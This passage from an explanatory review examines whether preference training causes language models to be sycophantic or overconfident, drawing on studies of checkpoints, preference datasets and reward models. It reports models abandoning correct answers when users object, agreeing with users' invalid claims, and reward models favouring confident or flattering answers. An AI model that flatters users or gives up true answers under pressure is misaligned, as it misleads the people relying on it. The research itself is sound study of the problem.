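|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.1 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Science | 9.3 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

Accuracy differed by less than three points between the two PPO runs, so most of the difference in calibration must come from the confidence the models stated. Because only the reward model changed, the runs are much better evidence of a reward's effect than any comparison of finished models.

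A third run used the original reward model but no prompts that asked for confidence. Its calibration error was lower than the SFT model's on four of the six sets. On each of those four, accuracy rose by slightly more than the error fell, which suggests that the error fell because the model was right more often, not because it was less confident.

These experiments support the claims of difference, stage and reward for the public models the researchers tested. They do not show that raters liked high confidence scores, because preference datasets seldom contain such scores. The reward models may have extended a penalty for hedging to a kind of text that no rater had judged, or they may have inherited the preference for high scores from the language models they were built on. The developers probably did not intend this preference, since they had no reason to reward confidence in wrong answers.

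### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to raters who like agreement, but the evidence from base models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that large base models already tended to agree with the user's stated opinions, and that preference training neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A year later, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

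Yao and colleagues argue that such studies often measure different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer after the user objects.

They also separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how certain the model was beforehand. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, so the right answer leads by log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. A suggestion that shifts the log odds by 1 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. If a tuned model gives the same answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the lead is 3.46, and a suggestion that shifts the log odds by 3 doesn't change its answer. Counting only changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion shifted its log odds three times as far.

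By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's opinion swayed the models more than an unreliable stranger's, and tuning mostly preserved this ranking of sources. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested almost never abandoned the correct answers they were most certain of, while the released assistants abandoned 6 to 52 per cent of theirs.

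The habit of giving way had already appeared after SFT. In the Tülu 3 series, the SFT model gave way most often and DPO reduced the habit, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference training can therefore reduce a behaviour in one model and increase it in another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from three other tests. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses from the base model, the model after SFT and the model after preference training.

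| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Affirming the user in personal matters | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The changes before preference training were usually much larger. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That round was not meant to reward such agreement, so the rise was probably a by-product.

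Base models score high in the first row, which seems to contradict the finding that they keep their answers, but the two results come from different tests. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated from simple disagreement to cited sources, and a language model judged the free-form replies. A base model may treat a citation as evidence even if it keeps its answer after a bare "Are you sure?".

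These results are evidence against preference training as the main cause of sycophancy in the three models. Raters could still be its original source, because much of the SFT data came from stronger assistants that had gone through preference training.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Researchers do not need to compare models to study whether raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that raters prefer an answer when the other 22 are equal.

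The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in new pairs of answers, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, so the data rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

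Most of the team worked at Anthropic, so they could also test the reward model the company had used for Claude 2. Selecting answers with it increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. When they added a dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same reward model selected more truthful ones. This is unusually direct evidence that the feedback for a commercial assistant sometimes ranked sycophantic answers above truthful ones. The paper supports the claim that training rewarded sycophancy, but not that developers intended it to, since the paper treats sycophancy as unwanted.

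Agreement is not always a fault, since a user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge both the user's claim and how much each answer agreed with the user. They applied this method to Anthropic's data, to votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

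| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is preferred in general. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answers.

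For each of their three models, Yang and colleagues also computed a direction in the activations that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. In the preference data for all three, the preferred answers lay further toward agreement than the rejected ones. The direction may partly measure a cheerful tone, since texts with words such as "glad" and "fun" scored high. But if it does capture sycophancy, the feedback favoured sycophancy for all three models, even though preference training raised the benchmark scores in fewer than half the cases. Comparing checkpoints would then have missed this reward.

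### Substitute raters and public reward models

An outsider's experiment measures the preferences of the raters it recruits, which may differ from those of a developer's raters. Raters in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment disagreed even on whether to favour agreement with invalid moral claims. The two groups also judged different answers under different instructions, so the disagreement may not come from the people alone. A developer's raters might be paid experts with a long rulebook, and an experiment with volunteers would reveal little about their preferences. Juzek and Ward recruited raters from the region where developers often hire, but they could not copy the instructions or the working conditions.

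Public reward models may also differ from the developer's private one. The two that Christian and colleagues compared, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, gave high scores to different words. Scoring the edited answers with several reward models built on different language models would at least show which preferences are widely shared. If all of them score the compliment higher, the developer's reward model is more likely to have done so too, although models trained on the same public data can share errors.

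### Features that spread with rewarded ones

Even with the right raters, a test of one feature may miss the reason it spread, because rewarding other features can increase it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using a language model to grade its answers, and told the grader to emphasise values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, none of which requires agreement with false claims. After 1,000 steps, the trained models agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

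If compliments spread only because raters liked warm answers, which often opened with a compliment, raters might be indifferent between equally warm answers with and without one. Someone who ran only that test would correctly conclude that raters did not care about compliments, but would be wrong to conclude that preference training had not caused compliments to spread.

A regression on existing preference data, by contrast, can attribute the effect of an unmeasured feature to a measured one. If answers that agree with the user also tend to be better organised, and organisation is not among the 23 features, agreement will seem more popular than it is. Editing the answers avoids this error because their organisation stays the same.

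To test whether compliments became more common because raters rewarded warmth, the researcher could give raters four versions of each answer, warm or neutral in tone and with or without a compliment. If raters prefer the warm versions and ignore the compliments, a researcher with the training data could train one model on the original preference pairs and another on pairs in which warm answers win only half the time. If compliments become more common only in the first model, rewarding warmth probably caused the increase.
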